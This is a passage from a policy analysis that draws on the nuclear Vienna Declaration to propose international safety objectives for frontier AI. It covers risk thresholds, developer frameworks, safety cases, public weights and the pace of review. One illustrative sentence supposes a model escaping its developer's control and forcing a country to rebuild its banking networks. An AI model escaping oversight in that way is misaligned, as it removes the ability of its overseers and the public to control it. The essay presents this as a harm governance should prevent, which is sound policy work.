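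For old reactors, however, even the binding text leaves the most expensive decisions to national regulators. The Commission can easily check whether a country has adopted the words "reasonably practicable", but would find it much harder to prove that a regulator was wrong to let an operator go without a filtered vent. Legal force makes the most difference to new plants, to deadlines and to governments that would otherwise do nothing.

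The EU could pass such a law because its members had already agreed that a qualified majority can adopt nuclear safety rules that also bind the states that voted against them. The Convention's parties have never agreed to anything similar. The directive also influenced the declaration. According to the German governments' page, the EU members' united front in Vienna got their objectives into the declaration and so gave them worldwide scope.

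### Whether a binding text would have done more

Defenders of the declaration reply that the realistic alternative was a treaty amendment that many countries would not have joined. Wanner told World Nuclear News that "too many countries" would have been unable to ratify it for domestic reasons. Berdennikov, for Russia, argued that everyone at the conference could be expected to implement a decision consistently only if it was reached by consensus.

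Wanner's point is persuasive, since the countries likely to ratify an amendment mostly had such rules already. Under the declaration, the United States, Russia, China and India all face questions about the same objective, and in 2023 every party operating plants could at least describe how it met the principles. Berdennikov's claim is weaker, because the parties reached consensus partly by leaving each government to decide what consistent implementation meant. An amendment would also have had an advantage even with few members, because a government that ratified it could not later have relaxed its rules without breaching a treaty.

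## What carries over to safety objectives for frontier AI

Writers on AI governance seem not to have discussed the Vienna Declaration, although they often borrow from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In these works, the main models for international agreements are the IAEA, arms control and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while reactor safety is mostly a model for domestic regulation. The declaration fits neither category because it is an international agreement about reactor safety, which may be why it has attracted so little attention.

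*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the Convention in at least one footnote. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that wants a global AI framework centred on the United Nations. It credits the IAEA with combining "rigorous inspections" and technical assistance. But the IAEA carries out those inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to catch countries diverting nuclear material to weapons, whereas the Convention relies on peer review.

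Other proposals also combine safety with weapons control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests an international agency to harmonise and monitor national AI rules, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

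### What governments have not agreed

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone has to act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

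AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might promise tighter security once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. This threshold describes what the model could contribute to, but not how likely the harm is or how many people it would affect. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such thresholds also often leave out outside factors, such as who might attack and how.

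Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds compared with some baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Each company can then truthfully report that it has added very little risk while the total keeps rising.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that companies have taken over a decision that belongs to society. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks, and the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept. The paper is mainly about military AI and is dismissive of existential risk, but someone who takes that risk seriously has at least as much reason to want governments to set the threshold for acceptable risk.

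Governments have so far relied largely on companies' promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to define when a risk would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve resulting frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

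The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field. But some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. The Convention's parties used "as appropriate" in the declaration for much the same reason, to leave themselves room to decide later.

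Laws are beginning to enforce these promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines could encourage companies to make vaguer promises, because a vague promise carries less risk of a fine than a precise one.

The British government now wants states to agree on something themselves. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails":

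- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on human control comes closest to a safety objective, but it does not specify which failures governments would refuse to accept. Disclosure and independent checks are ways to achieve an objective, and they work better if everyone knows what it is.

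The United States may again be the hardest country to persuade. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg, according to the Deccan Herald, India's call for a global compact on AI clashed with the American rejection of "centralised control and global governance of AI". The AI objectives that the G20 Research Group published in September 2026 are about prosperity and helping workers adapt, and companies support them voluntarily. But in 2015 the United States accepted a declaration that created no new authority or legal obligations. A similar text on AI would at least avoid the objection to centralised control.

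### The three principles rewritten for AI

The illustrative version below keeps the declaration's structure and defines an unacceptable event by the response it would force on people outside the company.

1. Developers are to design, train and deploy new frontier models with the objective of preventing serious accidents and misuse. If one happens, the objective is to avoid harm that comes too early for protective measures to work, and harm large enough to require long-term protective measures.
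2. Developers are to reassess existing models regularly for as long as people use them, and to make reasonably practicable safety improvements promptly.
3. National rules are to take into account international standards for frontier AI, and good practices that governments identify when they review one another.

Suppose criminals use a model to find flaws in the software that controls water pumps and write attacks that exploit them. If the developer notices within hours, blocks the accounts and warns the water companies in time to fix the flaws, the event is neither early nor large. If the pumps stop in 200 towns before anyone notices a problem, it is early. If the companies then have to run the pumps by hand for a year while they replace their control systems, it is also large.

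The same definitions would cover both an engineered virus that led to a year of travel restrictions and a model that escaped its developer's control and forced a country to rebuild its banks' computer networks. Governments could therefore agree on the objective without first agreeing on which of these dangers is most likely. The objective would also cover dangers nobody has listed yet, which matters because most of the companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

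### Applying the objective to new models

Instruments can detect a release of radioactivity and trace it to a plant, but AI has no agreed equivalent of such a release. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the government could say only that the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Investigators might never find out which model the attackers used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

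There is also no counterpart to large release frequency. For misuse, a simple version might be:

Large events per year = serious attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds with the model's help × probability that nobody contains the harm in time

A numerical target would mean little at present, because whether a model met it would depend almost entirely on which expert the regulator asked. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts' estimates of serious attempts range from 1 to 100 a year, and their estimates of the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If they all agree that one successful attack in ten would go uncontained, their estimates range from one large event in 100,000 years to one in ten years. Unlike earthquakes, attackers also look for the weakest safeguard and change their methods when it improves.

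Tests of a model's abilities help with only part of this calculation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions very well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Small changes to a test's wording can also change the result significantly.

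A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk stays below a set limit, is the closest equivalent to a demonstration of practical elimination. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a template for arguing that a model lacks the capability to carry out serious cyberattacks. This argument no longer holds once models gain that capability, and developers then have to show that their safeguards would work. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

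Governments could still adopt the objective without a numerical target, since the Vienna Declaration doesn't have one either. But reactor engineers already had accident models, containment designs and frequency estimates to help them work out what the declaration required. AI developers would have much less technical knowledge to help them interpret the objective.

### Improving existing models

Principle 2 was a compromise because refitting an old reactor can cost billions. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often add a filter against dangerous requests within days, or withdraw the model. Some changes would still be expensive or disruptive, such as retraining a model or withdrawing one that hospitals depend on. But there is generally much less reason to treat old models more leniently than new ones, so "reasonably practicable" should require far more of a hosted model than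 of a 1980s reactor.

A duty to keep improving a model after release would achieve very little if the model's weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safety filters. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies, so nearly all the protection has to come before publication. The developer would need to assess how the model would behave without its safeguards, and allow for better tools that people might later connect to it.

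Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publication, so many of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed include security requirements for developers. An AI declaration would probably have to treat protecting unpublished weights as part of Principle 1, much as reactor designers treat containment.

The parties to the declaration never defined a "new" plant, and a "new" model would be even harder to define because developers update their models often, and other companies adapt them and build them into products. One solution would be to apply Principle 1 again whenever a model becomes much more capable or gains access to powerful new tools, and before its developer publishes its weights.

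### Standards and the pace of review

Principle 3 could refer to the IAEA's safety standards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published general standards on risk management, but Ziosi and colleagues note that these mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate frontier models. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Safety objectives for frontier AI could eventually refer to these, though for now governments will only be discussing them.

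Government AI institutes could probably write standards faster than ISO and IEC. Kristina Fort, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommends that the institutes write them, but acknowledges that other countries might see the resulting standards as less legitimate. Only some countries have an AI institute, whereas the IAEA's committees are open to experts from any member state.

The part of Principle 3 about good practices would be easier to use immediately. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Governments could start by asking each developer why it has not adopted measures that a competitor has already found feasible.

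They would have to ask much more often than every three years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The table shows how much time horizons would grow over different intervals if the trend held.

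| Interval | Doublings | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| Seven and a half months, the gap between national reports and the review meeting in the Convention's 2026 cycle | 2.1 | 4 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Three years | 10 | 1,000 times |

If models could do one-hour tasks at one meeting, by the next they could do tasks that take a person about six months of full-time work. Even the national reports would be badly out of date by the time anyone discussed them. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a longer time horizon does not make a model more dangerous by the same factor. The trend could also slow down or speed up. But even at a quarter of that pace, time horizons would grow almost sixfold between meetings, so a three-year cycle would still be too slow.

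Some treaty proposals call for more frequent reviews. Scholefield and colleagues describe one under which governments would meet at least once a year to revise a limit on the computing power used to train models. They also describe a separate argument for revising such limits as often as "every couple of months". Nearly a hundred governments could not question one another in detail that often. But they could leave tests and capability thresholds to a technical body that meets every few months, and review the objective itself much less often, because a harm such as a year without a reliable water supply is equally unacceptable whichever model helped to cause it.

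### Whether a nuclear model fits AI at all

Critics of nuclear models for AI mostly have weapons control in mind. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that inspectors can find secret bomb programmes because bombs require rare materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is software and very hard to contain. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) adds that even tight controls on chips have reportedly not stopped large-scale smuggling to China. It also points out that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with its performance.

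These are serious objections to any plan to keep AI away from certain countries, but they have little force against the Convention, which does not restrict who may build a reactor or depend on finding hidden ones. The parties report on plants that everyone knows about. Horowitz and Kahn prefer international standards and agreements for the safe use of widely available technology, such as those of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The Convention is more like these than like the "export cartel" they criticise.

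A nuclear plant has one main purpose and stays in one place, but people use the same AI model for medicine, programming and thousands of other things. A filter that blocks help with dangerous viruses may also block a vaccine researcher. Regulators deciding which safety measures are reasonably practicable would therefore have to count these lost benefits, which are spread across the whole economy, as well as the developer's costs.

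Frontier models are also much harder to inspect than reactors. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, point out that nobody can directly analyse a deep learning system, or audit it against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than design. They would still have an expert agency license and oversee the industry, an approach that worked for aviation and nuclear power. They would combine this with research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

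Another difficulty is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, and that hypothetical dangers were distracting attention from harms already under way. The objective above does not depend on settling that dispute, because an event can be large in this sense without threatening human survival. But governments negotiating over AI have no accident comparable to Chernobyl or Fukushima, which gave the Convention's parties shared examples of what they wanted to avoid.

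Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals thinkable and help identify policies that would fail, and the differences between the two cases often matter most for that last use. This is a convincing reason to study nuclear precedents, but a weaker reason to copy them. Principle 2, for example, would do almost nothing about models with public weights if it were copied directly, but working out why shows that governments would have to act before the weights are published.
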